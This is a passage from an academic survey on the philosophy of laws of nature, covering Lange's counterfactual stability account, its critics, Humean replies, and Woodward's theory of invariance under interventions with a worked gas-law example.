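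Dorr's view has drawbacks too. It makes microscopic facts about the early universe depend counterfactually on whether Nixon presses a button today. Lewis also needs some dependence of this kind, because he lets history diverge shortly before Nixon presses it. Dorr concludes that counterfactual dependence is not enough for causation, so his view need not imply that causation runs backwards in time.

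Some suppositions also require a larger change to the past. Suppose everyone in the line of presidential succession was in Washington yesterday afternoon. If a big comet had hit the city then, the United States would have been left without a president. But no large comet was nearby, so in any history that obeys the laws, one must already have been on a collision course weeks or even years earlier. Astronomers would then probably have seen it coming, and the city might have been evacuated. Dorr thinks we can either accept that the conditional is false, or hold fixed the approximate history of the Earth but not that of the comet. The second option requires a series of flukes that keep astronomers from noticing the comet.

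Dorr also considers a counterpart to Frank. Lavinia has devoted her career to the claim that the first million years of history, together with the laws, entail that there is no glass of water on her lectern today. On Dorr's view, if someone had put one there, her career would have been devoted to a mistake. He finds this much easier to accept, because her claim is about that lectern. Laws can be simple enough for people to believe and care about, but a fact about the early universe that determines where a glass stands today is far too complicated for anyone to state in physical terms.

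Holguín and Teitel reply with a different Lavinia, who thinks that the actual history of the world is the best possible one and cares above all that it occurred, though she needn't be able to describe it. If we always hold the laws fixed, she has a reason to do whatever she expects to do, including buying lottery tickets, because if she did otherwise, the past would have been different. They conclude that even when making decisions, we sometimes hold the past fixed and sometimes the laws.

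Her preference is stranger than Frank's, so Dorr's position still seems the less problematic of the two. Determinism alone therefore does not refute nomic preservation. But this defence works only if some lawful pasts are almost identical to ours, and Lange himself does not want to rely on that.

### What happens offstage

In Lange's example from *Pride and Prejudice*, Mr Darcy and Elizabeth Bennet quarrelled two days ago. If he had asked her for a favour yesterday, she would have refused. Lange thinks we could know this long before anyone knew whether deterministic laws allow a past that differs only negligibly from the actual one, so its truth should not depend on the answer.

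Lange compares a supposition to the opening of a short story. The story begins with Darcy asking for a favour after a quarrel, and how he came to ask is not part of it. In that conversation, Lange says, claims about the earlier causes of the request are "offstage" and neither true nor false, so we need not suppose that a law was broken or that the past was different. He gives an example from his own life. He had left his keys inside his house, but the door was still unlocked, and his nine-year-old son remarked that if it had been locked, Lange could not have got them. Lange replied that if it had been locked, he would have locked it, and so would already have had his keys. The boy saw that they were not disagreeing, because his own story started with a locked door, while his father's included how it came to be locked.

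This describes ordinary conversation well, but it requires Lange to restrict the rule that if something would have been true, so would its logical consequences. A law covers all times, so it has consequences for the distant past. In the Darcy conversation, the law would still have held, but some of its consequences are offstage and have no truth value there. His reason for rejecting the approximate past is also weaker than it looks. People can know that a match would light without knowing the chemistry that makes it light, and they might know what Elizabeth would have said without knowing any chaos theory.

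### Walking on water

Another objection, which does not depend on determinism, comes from Ned Hall's 2011 review of Lange's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Hall asks us to assume that God does not exist, but that if she had, she might occasionally have intervened in the normal workings of nature. He thinks that in some contexts it is true to say that if Jesus had walked on water, there would have been a miracle, meaning such an intervention.

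Jesus's walking on water is consistent with the actual laws, because the molecules under his feet could have moved so as to hold him up, by an astronomically unlikely coincidence. So nomic preservation requires that, in every context, the laws would still have held if he had walked on water. But when people discuss the Bible story, they are not usually thinking of such a coincidence. Hall constructs more cases from events that the actual laws would permit only through an absurd coincidence, but that could easily have happened under different laws. In some conversations, we will find it more natural to suppose that the laws were different than to imagine the coincidence.

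Holguín and Teitel add cases that do not need a coincidence. In the nineteenth century Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light by sending a beam through the gaps of a spinning toothed wheel to a distant mirror and back. If he had recorded the same results with a slightly faster wheel, they say, the speed of light would have been slightly greater. Yet the laws allow the same results with a faster wheel, since some other part of the apparatus might have been different. They also give the example of someone who boasts that if he picked up the Empire State Building, he would dump it where he never had to look at it again. He is imagining something like Superman, rather than any freak events that might make the lift physically possible, and he is ignoring the fact that the pressure of two hands would make the building collapse.

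Lange's definition is especially vulnerable to such cases because it quantifies over all contexts. The set of laws is unstable if there is even one legitimate conversation in which we would not hold the laws fixed, however many others there are in which we would say instead that the water molecules must have moved strangely.

Lange cannot easily exclude the troublesome contexts. Hall doubts that anyone could say which ones to exclude without mentioning laws, and mentioning them would bring back the circularity that stability was meant to remove. Lange also needs a wide range of contexts to show that sets containing accidents are unstable. His argument about Smith's racing car and Jones's orange shirt, for instance, worked only because there is a conversation in which the regularity about the car would have given way. If he allows that range when testing accidents, he must also allow it when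 testing laws.

### Hidden suppositions and disguised beliefs

In a note to his first chapter, Lange offers two ways of explaining away apparent counterexamples, one of which is that the speaker may be supposing more than she says. He imagines a doctor who believed that a patient had been injected with arsenic. The patient lived, and the syringe turned out to have held something else. The doctor says that had it contained arsenic, they would have discovered that such a dose is not lethal as a matter of law. Lange thinks she is tacitly supposing that the patient would still have lived, which, together with the supposition that the syringe contained arsenic, contradicts the laws.

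His test for this is to ask the doctor whether the patient would still have lived had the syringe contained arsenic. She will say no, so the patient's survival would not have stayed the same under the supposition and must have been part of it. By contrast, a match would still have been dry had someone struck it, so we need not be supposing its dryness when we say that it would have lit.

The test does not help with walking on water. The supposition that Jesus walked on water is inconsistent with the laws only if the speaker tacitly adds something like "and the water behaved in the ordinary way". But someone who has a miracle in mind can say that the water would have been ordinary if Jesus had walked on it. Holguín and Teitel also object that if "I lift the Empire State Building" tacitly meant that I lift it by magic, we could know without any evidence that if I lifted it, I would do so by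 magic. We can know this, if at all, only from what we know about buildings and people.

Lange's other explanation is that some apparent counterfactuals express how we would change our beliefs. If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but it does not follow that someone else would have shot Kennedy if Oswald had not. Similarly, suppose a dial reading of 72.9 shows that an electron's mass is 9.11 × 10⁻³¹ kg. If we learned that the dial had actually pointed to 50, we would conclude that the mass was smaller. But if the dial had pointed to 50, the electron would not have been lighter, and something would have been wrong with the instrument.

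Someone who says that light would have been faster had Fizeau's wheel turned faster probably means that Fizeau's results would have led us to believe it was faster. Lange points out that such statements are hard to combine with a firm assertion of the facts. It is strange to say that the speed of light is definitely what we think it is, and that it would have been greater had the wheel turned faster. But we can comfortably say that nobody has ever walked on water, and that if Jesus had, it would have been a miracle.

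Holguín and Teitel would not concede even the Fizeau case. They accept that the intended reading becomes hard to hear once someone mentions the actual laws, but they do not think this shows that the reading was never available. Similarly, a person can truly say that everyone is at the meeting, meaning everyone in the department. If somebody objects that Barack Obama is not there, she can no longer simply repeat herself, but what she said was true.

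### Is the possible always closer?

Lange also argues generally that a law never gives way to an accident. Suppose that either some law or some accidental truth had been false. This is naturally possible, since the accidental truth could have been false without breaking any law. If something naturally possible had happened, whatever would then have been the case must also be naturally possible. It is naturally impossible for a law to be false, so the accidental truth would have been false and the law would still have held.

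If this argument is sound, we can reject Hall's conditional without examining any conversation about Jesus. It is naturally possible for Jesus to walk on water, so if he had done it, nothing naturally impossible would have happened.

But the principle about possibility is very close to the conclusion. Something is naturally possible if it is consistent with the laws. Applied to natural possibility, and to what might have happened as well as what would have, the principle implies the half of nomic preservation that Hall disputes, namely that no law might have been false if something consistent with the laws had been the case.

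The principle has some independent appeal. Nearly everyone accepts it for logical possibility, and Lange thinks it holds for every genuine kind of possibility. He knows it fails for looser kinds, such as the sense in which a box cannot hold more than six ounces of prunes, and he concludes that these are not genuine. So before applying the principle to laws, we have to know whether natural necessity resembles logical necessity or the limit on the prunes. Hall's example is evidence on this question, so we cannot dismiss it by assuming an answer.

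Lange offers the argument to explain why someone can consistently hold that context has great influence over counterfactuals but never overrides a law. He does not claim to have refuted his opponents. The argument succeeds as an explanation, but it does not give Hall a reason to change his mind.

### Demarest on context and nesting

Heather Demarest directs two arguments of this kind at Lange's more ambitious claim, that counterfactuals make the laws what they are. In *Do Counterfactuals Ground the Laws of Nature?* (2012), she argues that counterfactual sentences depend too much on context to determine the laws. (She also objects to the primitive counterfactual facts that Lange takes to lie behind them.)

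Lange's book offers an answer to the simplest form of this worry. The truth of a conditional about Caesar in Korea varies with the conversation, but whether something is a law does not, because a law has to hold in every conversation. Shifting conditionals could therefore determine a fixed set of laws. But this requirement also makes the definition very demanding, and the answer works only if there are no contexts like Hall's.

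Demarest also argues that Lange's view faces further counterexamples involving nested counterfactuals. The laws might hold under every single supposition consistent with them and still fail when one such supposition is nested inside another. Anyone who accepts a counterexample with one supposition will usually have to accept nested ones too. For example, if light would have been faster had Fizeau's wheel turned faster, then in that case, had he also flashed a lamp at the Moon, the light would have arrived sooner than our laws allow. Lange cannot avoid the problem by dropping nested conditionals, because he uses them to exclude sets of accidents that pass his test by luck and to show that the laws would still have been laws.

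### Weaker criteria

One way to weaken the criterion is to consider only reasonably normal suppositions. This would exclude walking on water, but not Fizeau's faster wheel. It would also exclude cases that the criterion handles well. For example, if all the air in a room had gathered near the ceiling for ten minutes, the people in the room would have suffocated. This supposition is highly abnormal, yet we use the actual laws to work out what would have happened.

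Another proposal, which Dorr attributes to earlier work by Lange and to Boris Kment, is that the laws would still have been laws but might not have been true. If Nixon had pressed the button, the broken law would still have been a law despite the exception. This allows Lewis's small violations. But if a law can be false, we cannot infer from its being a law that events would have conformed to it, and that inference was the main reason for linking laws with counterfactuals. A third proposal requires only that the laws would have held apart from small, local exceptions. The boast about the Empire State Building fails even this requirement, because the speaker ignores the actual laws throughout.

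We could instead restrict the contexts to those in which people are asking what would happen given the way nature works. The criterion then holds, and it correctly describes what engineers do when they consider a different design, or what Upgren does when he imagines the solar system in a star cluster. But it is true almost by definition, since we have chosen the contexts in which people keep the laws fixed. We can use it to apply laws we already know, but it doesn't help explain what makes them laws.

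A more informative version requires only that, for every supposition consistent with the laws, there is at least one context in which it is true that the laws would all still have held. All the cases above seem to meet this condition. In some conversations it is right to say that Jesus would have been held up by a freak motion of molecules, that Fizeau would have made an error, and that Nixon's past would have been minutely different. Many sets of accidental truths fail even this test. Washington's dying in infancy is logically consistent with his having been the first president, but there is no ordinary conversation in which it is right to say that he would still have become president if he had died in infancy.

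This version, however, gives up much of what Lange wanted from stability. To show that a set containing an accident was unstable, he needed only one context in which the accident would not have held. Now he would need a supposition under which the set fails in every context, and there may be none for a large, carefully chosen set. His proof that one of any two stable sets must contain the other also fails. It derived a contradiction from what the two sets imply about the same supposition, but if each set needs only one favourable context, the contexts can differ and no contradiction follows. So we could no longer use the proof to rank kinds of necessity by strength.

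## Why laws would hold under counterfactual conditions

Most philosophers who reject Lange's criterion still agree that we usually keep the laws fixed when we imagine things being different. Jaag and Loew, in *Humean laws and (nested) counterfactuals*, ask why we keep the laws fixed and not, say, the fact that there are wombats. The answer depends on what laws are, since on some views they constrain what happens and on others they only summarise it.

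### Laws that constrain events

In 1983, the philosopher David Armstrong proposed that a law is a relation between universals, which are properties that many things can share. If it is a law that all Fs are Gs, then being F necessitates being G, which is why each F is a G. The relation holds between the properties, not between the particular things that have them, so the law would be the same if there were more Fs, or Fs in other places, and any new F would have to be G. Being gold does not necessitate being smaller than a cubic mile, so an additional gold object could be larger.

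But Armstrong also thought that the relation is contingent, so some possible worlds contain an extra F and lack the relation. To conclude that the extra F would have been G, he has to assume that those worlds are further from ours than worlds that contain an extra F and keep the relation. Jaag and Loew mention Martin Tweedale's 1984 complaint that it is unclear how Armstrong's theory explains the robustness of laws. They add that whatever feature of the world we identify with the laws, we can still ask why we should keep that feature fixed rather than another.

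Maudlin thinks that laws are basic, and that the most important ones determine how the state of the world develops over time. He evaluates many counterfactuals by taking the state of the world at some moment, changing it just enough to make the supposition true, and using the laws to work out what follows. To find out whether there would be neap tides without the Moon, for example, we could take the world as it was in 1800, remove the Moon, leave everything else alone and calculate the tides. The laws cannot fail in the imagined situation, because we used them to construct it.

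Dorst (2018), in *The Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature*, accepts this recipe for a wide range of counterfactuals but finds Maudlin's explanation of it trivial. If we ask why we should reason this way, Maudlin can say only that the recipe correctly describes what would have happened. The recipe also keeps more than the laws fixed. Suppose you decline a bet on a purely chancy coin toss, and the coin lands heads. Had you bet on heads, you would have won, even though the laws allow tails. So we also have to keep fixed any chance outcome that the bet would not have influenced, and Maudlin has no deeper explanation of this either. This criticism is fair, but it does not show that Maudlin is wrong, since every explanation has to stop somewhere.

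### Essences

Essentialists such as Brian Ellis and Alexander Bird hold that the laws describe what it is to have a certain property. On this view, part of being electrically charged is repelling like charges, so anything that didn't repel them would not be charged. The laws are then necessary in the strongest sense, because no possible world contains charges that break Coulomb's law. This seems to explain the laws' robustness without assuming anything about which possible worlds are close to ours. If there had been an extra electron somewhere, it would have been negatively charged, because nothing without a negative charge could be an electron.

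Lange (2004), in *A Note on Scientific Essentialism, Laws of Nature, and Counterfactual Conditionals*, replies that essentialism leaves most of the robustness unexplained. He defines a "schproton" as a particle just like a proton but with half the mass. Had there been an extra electron somewhere, atoms would still have contained protons and not schprotons. The essence of the proton guarantees that any proton would have had the usual mass, but not that there would still have been protons. If we answer that atoms contain protons by nature, we still have to explain why there would have been atoms and not "schpatoms", which contain schprotons.

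Ellis answers that our world itself belongs to a natural kind, and that every world of this kind has the same basic particles as ours. He says we should consider only worlds of this kind when we evaluate a counterfactual. But the supposition is only about an electron and doesn't specify the kind of world it is in, so Lange regards Ellis's rule as a bare stipulation. Essentialists accuse Humeans of simply declaring that worlds with our laws are closest, and Ellis has done the same for worlds that share our world's essence.

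The essentialist also has trouble with suppositions that contradict a law. One of Maxwell's equations implies that no magnetic pole exists without its opposite. Physicists still consider what isolated poles would have been like, and assume that Maxwell's other three equations would have held. If the equations belong to the essence of the magnetic field, a world with isolated poles contains no magnetic fields, only something similar. It is then hard to see why this other thing would obey such similar equations. Ellis regarded all such conditionals as trivially true, which does not fit the care physicists take over them.

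Lange concedes that essentialism may have other advantages. But if he is right, essentialists explain the laws' robustness no better than Armstrong does. Both give the laws a special status, and both need a further assumption about closeness to derive robustness from it.

### Putting the counterfactuals first

Lange does not need this further assumption, because he thinks robustness makes a truth a law. He holds that some facts about what would have happened are basic facts about the world, such as the fact that two charges would have repelled each other in a situation that never arose. A truth is a law if facts of this kind make it a member of a stable set.

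In his 2009 book, Lange argues that this also makes a regress harmless. Suppose that some fact makes it a law that like charges repel. If that fact could easily have been otherwise, it is hard to see how it could make the law necessary. If the fact is itself necessary, another fact must make it so, and then another. Lange accepts this series. On his account, the law is necessary because it would have held under every supposition consistent with the laws. These counterfactual conditionals are necessary in the same way, because they too would have been true under every such supposition, as the nested conditionals in his definition require. The series can continue like this without ever needing a new kind of fact.

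The main complaint about this view is that we cannot clearly identify the basic facts. They cannot simply be whatever our counterfactual sentences describe, since the truth of a sentence like the one about Caesar in Korea varies with the conversation. Lange can say that such a sentence expresses different facts in different conversations, but we can pick out each of these facts only by uttering the sentence in a suitable conversation. By contrast, we can describe an electron's charge in several ways and measure it by several methods. In 2004 Lange left it open whether his reversal creates more problems than it avoids.

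### The best summary of a single electron

David Lewis offered the most influential Humean account of laws. On his view, the world is fundamentally just an arrangement of local qualities across space and time, called the Humean mosaic. None of these qualities constrains what happens elsewhere. Many true systems of statements describe the mosaic, and the simpler ones are often less informative. The laws are the generalizations in the system that best balances simplicity and information. Lewis thought we keep the laws fixed, or almost fixed, in counterfactual reasoning because a world's character depends heavily on which generalizations are laws there.

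Lange's best-known objection concerns a universe that contains nothing but one electron throughout its history. In its simple form, the argument has four premises:

1. Our laws allow there to be only a single electron.
2. If something that our laws allow had been the case, our laws would still have been laws.
3. The best summary of a universe with a single electron would not include Coulomb's law, which would make the summary longer and describe nothing that happens there.
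4. On Lewis's account, a generalization is a law in a world only if it belongs to the best summary of that world.

The first two premises imply that Coulomb's law would still have been a law if there had been only one electron, but the other two imply that it would not have been.

A Humean can reject the second premise and say that the laws would still have been true but might not have been laws. Coulomb's law is true in the lonely universe, though only because there are no pairs of charges to violate it. The nested form of the argument is meant to rule out this reply:

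1. Had there been only a single electron, then had there been more, they would have repelled each other as Coulomb's law requires.
2. This is true only if, in the closest world with a single electron, it is true that further electrons would have repelled each other.
3. Which worlds are closest to that world depends on its own laws, not on ours.
4. On Lewis's account, Coulomb's law is not a law there.
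5. So nothing makes a world in which the additional electrons repel each other closer to it than one in which they do not.

The conditional inside the nested one is then not true in the lonely universe, which contradicts the first premise.

Not everyone trusts judgements about such universes. Helen Beebee has argued that these intuitions come from a picture of laws as governing events, which Humeans reject. Haufe and Slater are sympathetic to Lange's own account, but in *Where No Mind Has Gone Before* they find his criticism of the Humean view unconvincing. But Jaag and Loew, who are Humeans, think that Humeans cannot simply ignore nested counterfactuals. On Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation, a throw causes a window to break if the window would not have broken without it, so "had I thrown a stone, my throw would have caused the window to break" contains one counterfactual inside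 another. Some scientific examples also involve worlds very different from ours. For example, had the universe begun with twice as much mass-energy, the extra mass-energy would have caused it to expand at a different rate.

Humeans could replace the third premise with a rule that our own laws must hold at every step, however many suppositions we nest. Ned Hall similarly suggests considering only worlds where our laws are true, whenever the suppositions are consistent with those laws. Both repairs give the right answer about the electrons. Lange objects that they abandon Lewis's reason for keeping the laws fixed. If we keep a law because of its importance to the world we are considering, we have no reason to keep Coulomb's law when we start from a world where it has none.

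### What counterfactual reasoning is for

Several Humeans have responded by looking for a better reason. Dorst considers two investigators at the scene of a car accident. The driver says he was going 30 miles per hour, and the investigators ask how long the tyre tracks would have been at that speed. They hold the road, the tyres and the weather fixed and calculate the length using the actual laws. If the tracks would have been shorter than the ones they see, they conclude that he was driving faster, and only then learn that their supposition was contrary to fact. They use the actual laws because they want to know about the actual car, and they could learn nothing about it from other laws.

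The same purpose explains why we keep chance outcomes fixed. If the anti-lock brakes failed by chance, regardless of the car's speed, and the on-board computer recorded this, the investigators should include the failure in their calculation. Otherwise they would expect tracks of the wrong length. Dorst concludes that a god who knew every fact would have no use for counterfactuals.

Jaag and Loew begin with prediction. A physicist can't take every body in the universe into account when calculating how a rock will move, so she supposes that there is nothing but the rock and the Earth's gravity, and works out what the rock would do. The answer is approximately right for the actual rock because distant bodies make little difference to it. To check this, she can add a distant body to the imagined situation and calculate what would change, which is a nested counterfactual. On this view, someone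 who supposes that there is only one electron, and then adds others, is testing whether a simple model can safely leave them out. She uses the actual laws at both steps because she wants each step to tell her about the actual world.

This is a better reason than Lewis's, and it also covers the nested cases, but it does not apply to all counterfactual reasoning. Jaag and Loew admit that when we ask what would happen if beavers ruled Denmark, we may not be trying to predict anything. Dorst thinks that we keep using a method we acquired for practical reasons. Hildebrand, in *The Ideology of Pragmatic Humeanism*, raises a different problem for Humeans who define the best summary by its usefulness to creatures with our goals, abilities and limitations. He argues that some of the concepts they rely on are modal, meaning they concern what is possible or necessary. If so, these Humeans may be assuming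 some of what they hoped to explain.

A third Humean, Harjit Bhogal, also accepts that the laws would still have been laws in the lonely universe. In *Necessities Overboard*, he summarises a view he first published in 2020. Scientists explain particular events by bringing them under general patterns. Humeans explain the general patterns by the particular events, so their explanation runs in the opposite direction and is not part of science. When scientists imagine a single electron, they can therefore ignore the Humean explanation and suppose that Coulomb's law is still a law. By Humean standards this scenario is impossible, but Bhogal thinks it is no less useful to science.

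### Lange's rejoinder and Bhogal's answer

In a 2022 reply to all of these views, Lange argues that the position of Dorst and of Jaag and Loew is unstable. They accept that further electrons would have repelled each other in the lonely universe, but deny that any law of repulsion would have held there. It is then unclear why the electrons would have repelled each other. Bhogal broadly agrees with Lange on this point. Jaag and Loew had already answered a similar question by saying that suppositions are tools for learning about the actual world, not windows into distant worlds whose features need explaining. Their answer is consistent, but it will satisfy only someone who already doubts that the conditionals describe anything beyond the actual world.

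Lange's main objection is that Bhogal's exception for the Humean explanation of laws is ad hoc. Suppose that utilitarianism is necessarily true. When we ask what would have happened had Jones pulled the trigger, we hold both utilitarianism and arithmetic fixed. Lange asks why we should set aside the Humean account of laws, which is supposed to be just as necessary, when we imagine a single electron.

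Bhogal replies that we often ignore how one kind of fact depends on another. Economists ask how share prices would move if information travelled instantly and at no cost. This is physically impossible, but they do not calculate how new laws of physics would affect companies that rely on satellite navigation. If asked how much a casino would earn from 100 million plays on a slot machine, an economist may just multiply the expected profit per play by 100 million, even though the machine would wear out long before that. Bhogal adds that people who think moral facts depend on our attitudes can still say that killing for fun would be wrong even if they approved of it.

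These examples largely answer the charge that Bhogal has invented a special exception. But the slot machine is also a counterexample to nomic preservation, if we accept the economist's answer. The laws allow someone to play 100 million times, since repairs or a freak of molecular motion could keep the machine working, but the economist is imagining neither. Bhogal says he does not accept the principle in full generality. Lange would reply that the economist tacitly supposes the machine survives by magic. Their dispute rests on different views of necessity. Lange thinks that a necessary truth must hold under every possible supposition, while Bhogal thinks that different kinds of explanation give rise to different kinds of possibility, and that no single kind has authority over all our reasoning.

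### The argument from experiment

Dewar and Weatherall (2026), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, argue that the Humean account cannot make sense of experiments. Experimenters often set up conditions that have never existed, to find out whether a regularity extends to them. In April 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted placed a compass needle parallel to a wire and found that it turned towards a right angle when a current ran through the wire. Others had tried with the needle already at a right angle to the wire and had seen no movement. Historians disagree about whether Ørsted planned the new arrangement, but his discovery led others to create more new arrangements. André-Marie Ampère soon showed that two parallel currents attract or repel each other depending on their directions.

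Dewar and Weatherall's central example is an imaginary world with three kinds of particle, called rock, paper and scissor. Paper destroys rock whenever they meet, and scissor destroys paper. Rock and scissor have never met. A physicist named Lucy plans to bring them together, but she decides to sail around the world instead, and nobody ever does the experiment. We would ordinarily say that Lucy missed a chance to learn something. But on the Humean account there may have been nothing for her to learn, because the best summary of her world doesn't have to include a law about rock and scissor.

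A Humean might reply that real laws are more connected than this, and that the other collisions may already determine a law that rock beats scissor. Dewar and Weatherall ask why anyone should then pay for the experiment. Its sponsors could instead pay a mathematician to work out the best summary of past collisions. The Humean can add that rock and scissor may have collided elsewhere, so Lucy could be finding out about those collisions. But some experiments create conditions that occur nowhere else in nature.

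On Lewis's theory, if Lucy had done the experiment, either rock or scissor would have won. But the worlds in which rock wins are as close as those in which scissor wins, so "rock would have won" and "scissor would have won" are both false. This counts against the idea, which might seem right, that there would have been a law for her to find.

Suppose that Lucy does the experiment and rock wins. She will think that even if the particles had never met, it would still have been true that rock would beat scissor. Dewar and Weatherall say that Humeans cannot accept this if they look to the laws of the imagined world. But Jaag and Loew's rule gives the right answer, because it keeps the actual laws fixed and this law belongs to the best summary of Lucy's actual world. The rule does not help when nobody does the experiment, because then there is no actual law to keep fixed.

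Dewar and Weatherall also argue that Humeans have no reason to expect the best summary of our region to fit the rest of the universe. Humeans usually reply that everyone faces the problem of induction. Dewar and Weatherall answer that the problem is worse for Humeans, because they deny that anything makes later events resemble earlier ones. They compare Humeans to someone who knows that a coin's tosses are independent, and so can't conclude from a hundred heads in a row that it always lands heads.

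The comparison seems too strong. Someone can deny that anything forces events to be regular and still think it very likely that events are regular. Dewar and Weatherall reply that such a person's expectations are about the actual mosaic, not about one that an experimenter might bring about. But if Lucy performs her experiment, the result will be part of the actual mosaic. Experiments that nobody performs are a more serious difficulty. Humeans can say that there is no fact about how those would have turned out, unless the rest of the world settles it. This may rarely matter if the actual laws are as unified as physicists hope, but experimenters don't think about their work this way.

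Dewar and Weatherall conclude that a theory of laws must meet two conditions. The regularities in different regions must belong to a single system, and they must be robust under small local changes. Most views on which laws constrain events meet both conditions, as does Lange's, so the argument does not help us choose between them.

### Why there must be accidents

Dorst and Lange, in *The Necessity of Accidents*, propose a test that separates the theories differently. Suppose that the laws settled everything, including how the universe began. There would be no accidents, and any supposition contrary to fact would contradict a law. Nomic preservation requires laws to hold only under suppositions consistent with all of them, so it would require nothing of these laws beyond being true. They would also lose their usual part in causal explanation. We use Newton's second law to explain a body's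 acceleration partly because it tells us how the body would have accelerated under twice the force. But in a world without accidents, twice the force would itself have broken a law. Dorst and Lange conclude that truths which cannot do the work of laws are not laws. An adequate theory should therefore imply that if there are laws, there are accidents too. (They leave aside truths that are necessary in some stronger sense, as well as nearly empty universes like that of the single electron.)

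One might object that most of the laws could still hold under a supposition that contradicts one of them. Dorst and Lange imagine a world that contains only two bodies, which are 10 centimetres apart at a certain time, supposedly as a matter of law. Had they been 5 centimetres apart, the electrical force between them would have been four times as great. We let the distance vary and keep the force law, just as we would if the distance were an accident, so Dorst and Lange see no reason to call the distance a law.

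Most of the theories fail the test. Maudlin's basic laws could allow only one possible history. Armstrong's relations could likewise necessitate every state of affairs, and if a world has an essence, as Ellis thinks, that essence could include everything that ever happens. Lewis's account fails if the universe is ever in a very simple state and the laws are deterministic in both directions of time. The best summary would then include a description of that state, because it would add so much information in so few words, and everything else would follow from the summary.

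Dorst's account and the similar one by Jaag and Loew pass because they define the best summary by how well it helps people make predictions. Nobody could predict a tennis ball's path from the state of the whole universe at some distant moment, so a description of that state would not be a law. Lange's account passes because it requires a law to belong to a stable set that leaves out some truths. He has an independent reason for this requirement, since the set of all truths is only trivially stable.

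The theories that pass the test therefore include those of both authors, one a Humean and the other not. They present the test as one consideration among several, and how much it counts depends on what we expect of laws. Someone who thinks that laws are whatever produces or constrains events can say that laws which settled everything would produce or constrain events more completely than ours do.

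## Robustness as a matter of degree

By Lange's criterion, the regularity linking a car's pedal to its speed and the fact that all the coins in Clinton's pocket are dimes are both accidents, and neither is closer to being a law. Yet a driver can use the pedal regularity to control her car, while nobody can turn pennies into dimes by putting them in Clinton's pocket. Haavelmo used the pedal example to argue that relationships differ in what he called autonomy. He suggested that a relationship is more autonomous the larger the class of circumstances in which it would hold. A change to the engine can disrupt the pedal relationship but not the laws of thermodynamics, which help to explain how the engine works.

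The philosopher James Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, developed this idea into a theory of explanation. He thinks most of the generalizations scientists use outside physics and chemistry are neither laws nor mere accidents, but have a kind of robustness that comes in degrees. He calls this robustness invariance and defines it in terms of interventions.

### Interventions

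Suppose that in some region air pressure alone determines both whether a storm comes and what a barometer reads. A falling barometer is then a good sign of a storm. But if someone intervened on the barometer by nailing its needle at randomly chosen readings, storms would come as often as before.

More exactly, let G be a generalization according to which changes in X bring about changes in Y. A process I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

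1. I changes X from the value it would otherwise have had, and the change in X is entirely due to I.
2. According to G, this change in X changes the value of Y.
3. I changes Y, if at all, only through X. It does not affect any other cause of Y, except for causes that lie on the path from I through X to Y, and it does not alter how Y depends on its other causes. The same is true of anything that causes I.
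4. I is not correlated with any other cause of Y, again except for those on the path.

A drug trial can violate either of the last two conditions. If patients recover partly because they are pleased to be in the treatment group, the assignment affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug, which violates condition 3. If the healthier patients happen to end up in the treatment group, the assignment violates condition 4. But if the drug works by killing a bacterium, it does not matter that the assignment is correlated with the bacterium's death, because that death lies on the path from the drug to recovery.

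An intervention need not involve people, since a natural process can meet all four conditions. The definition uses the notion of a cause, so Woodward cannot use it to explain causation in non-causal terms. But it does not assume that X causes Y, so we can use interventions to find out whether X does.

A generalization is invariant if it makes sense to intervene on its variables and it would continue to hold under at least some of those interventions. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, put this in terms of counterfactuals. Suppose G is the claim that Y = g(X), and X actually has the value x. For G to be invariant, there must be some other value x′, with g(x′) different from g(x), such that if an intervention had set X to x′, Y would have been g(x′).

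Woodward requires that we test a generalization by intervening on the variables it relates, because every truth would hold under some changes to other things. The coins in Clinton's pocket would still all have been dimes if Mars had been somewhere else or China had had a different leader. To test this generalization by intervention, we have to read it as a claim about changes, namely that moving a coin into the pocket makes it a dime. That claim is false, since a penny put there stays a penny. The link between barometers and storms fails the same test, even if it holds under many background changes.

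This also explains why some generalizations seem to support counterfactuals without being at all like laws. In an example that Woodward adapts from Aardon Lyon, a museum hangs all its paintings by Sisley in room 18. Someone in room 17 asks whether a certain painting is a Sisley, and a guard truthfully answers that if it were, it would be in room 18. Woodward calls this a passive counterfactual because it is about what we could infer if the painting were a Sisley. Invariance requires the corresponding active counterfactual to be true, but it is false that if someone hung a Sisley in room 17, it would be in room 18.

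### Explaining without a law

Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by deducing it from a law and the circumstances. In a standard counterexample, we deduce that Mr Jones will not become pregnant from the facts that he takes birth control pills and that no man who takes them becomes pregnant, but the pills are irrelevant. Woodward's view is that this deduction fails to explain the outcome because the outcome would have been the same without the pills. He thinks an explanation has to show how the outcome would have been different if the factors it cites had been different.

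A generalization can support some counterfactuals without being a law. Consider a kind of spring that pulls back with a force proportional to its extension. The formula fails if the spring is overstretched, very hot or cut, and most other springs follow a different formula or none. Within its limits, though, the formula correctly implies how much harder the spring would have pulled had someone stretched it further. For Woodward, this is enough to explain why the spring pulls as hard as it does. We need to know that the spring is within those limits, but not exactly where they lie. Physicists similarly used Maxwell's equations to explain electromagnetic phenomena long before they knew under what conditions the equations break down.

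Some laws are not invariant. The law that no body can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it does not describe how one variable changes with another, so there is nothing to intervene on. Woodward concludes that we cannot use it to explain why a particular body moves more slowly than light.

### Carbon dioxide in two containers

The gas laws show how one generalization can be more invariant than another. For one mole of gas, the ideal gas law is PV = RT, where P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and R a constant. Van der Waals's equation adds two corrections:

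> (P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT, or equivalently P = RT/(V − b) − a/V².

The constant b reflects the size of the molecules, which leaves less room for them to move in, and a reflects their attraction to one another, which reduces the pressure. For carbon dioxide, a is about 3.64 bar·litre² and b about 0.0427 litres, for one mole. At 300 K, RT is about 24.94 bar·litres. The two equations then give these pressures:

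| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 litres | 24.94/24 = 1.039 bar | 1.041 − 0.006 = 1.035 bar | 0.4% |
| 1 litre | 24.94/1 = 24.9 bar | 26.1 − 3.6 = 22.4 bar | 11% |

Suppose the gas starts at 24 litres and someone slowly pushes in a piston, keeping the temperature at 300 K, until the volume is 1 litre. This is an intervention on the volume. According to the ideal gas law, the pressure would rise to 24.9 bar, but the real pressure would be about 22 bar, close to what van der Waals's equation gives. So the ideal gas law correctly describes small changes around 24 litres but not this large one, while van der Waals's equation describes both.

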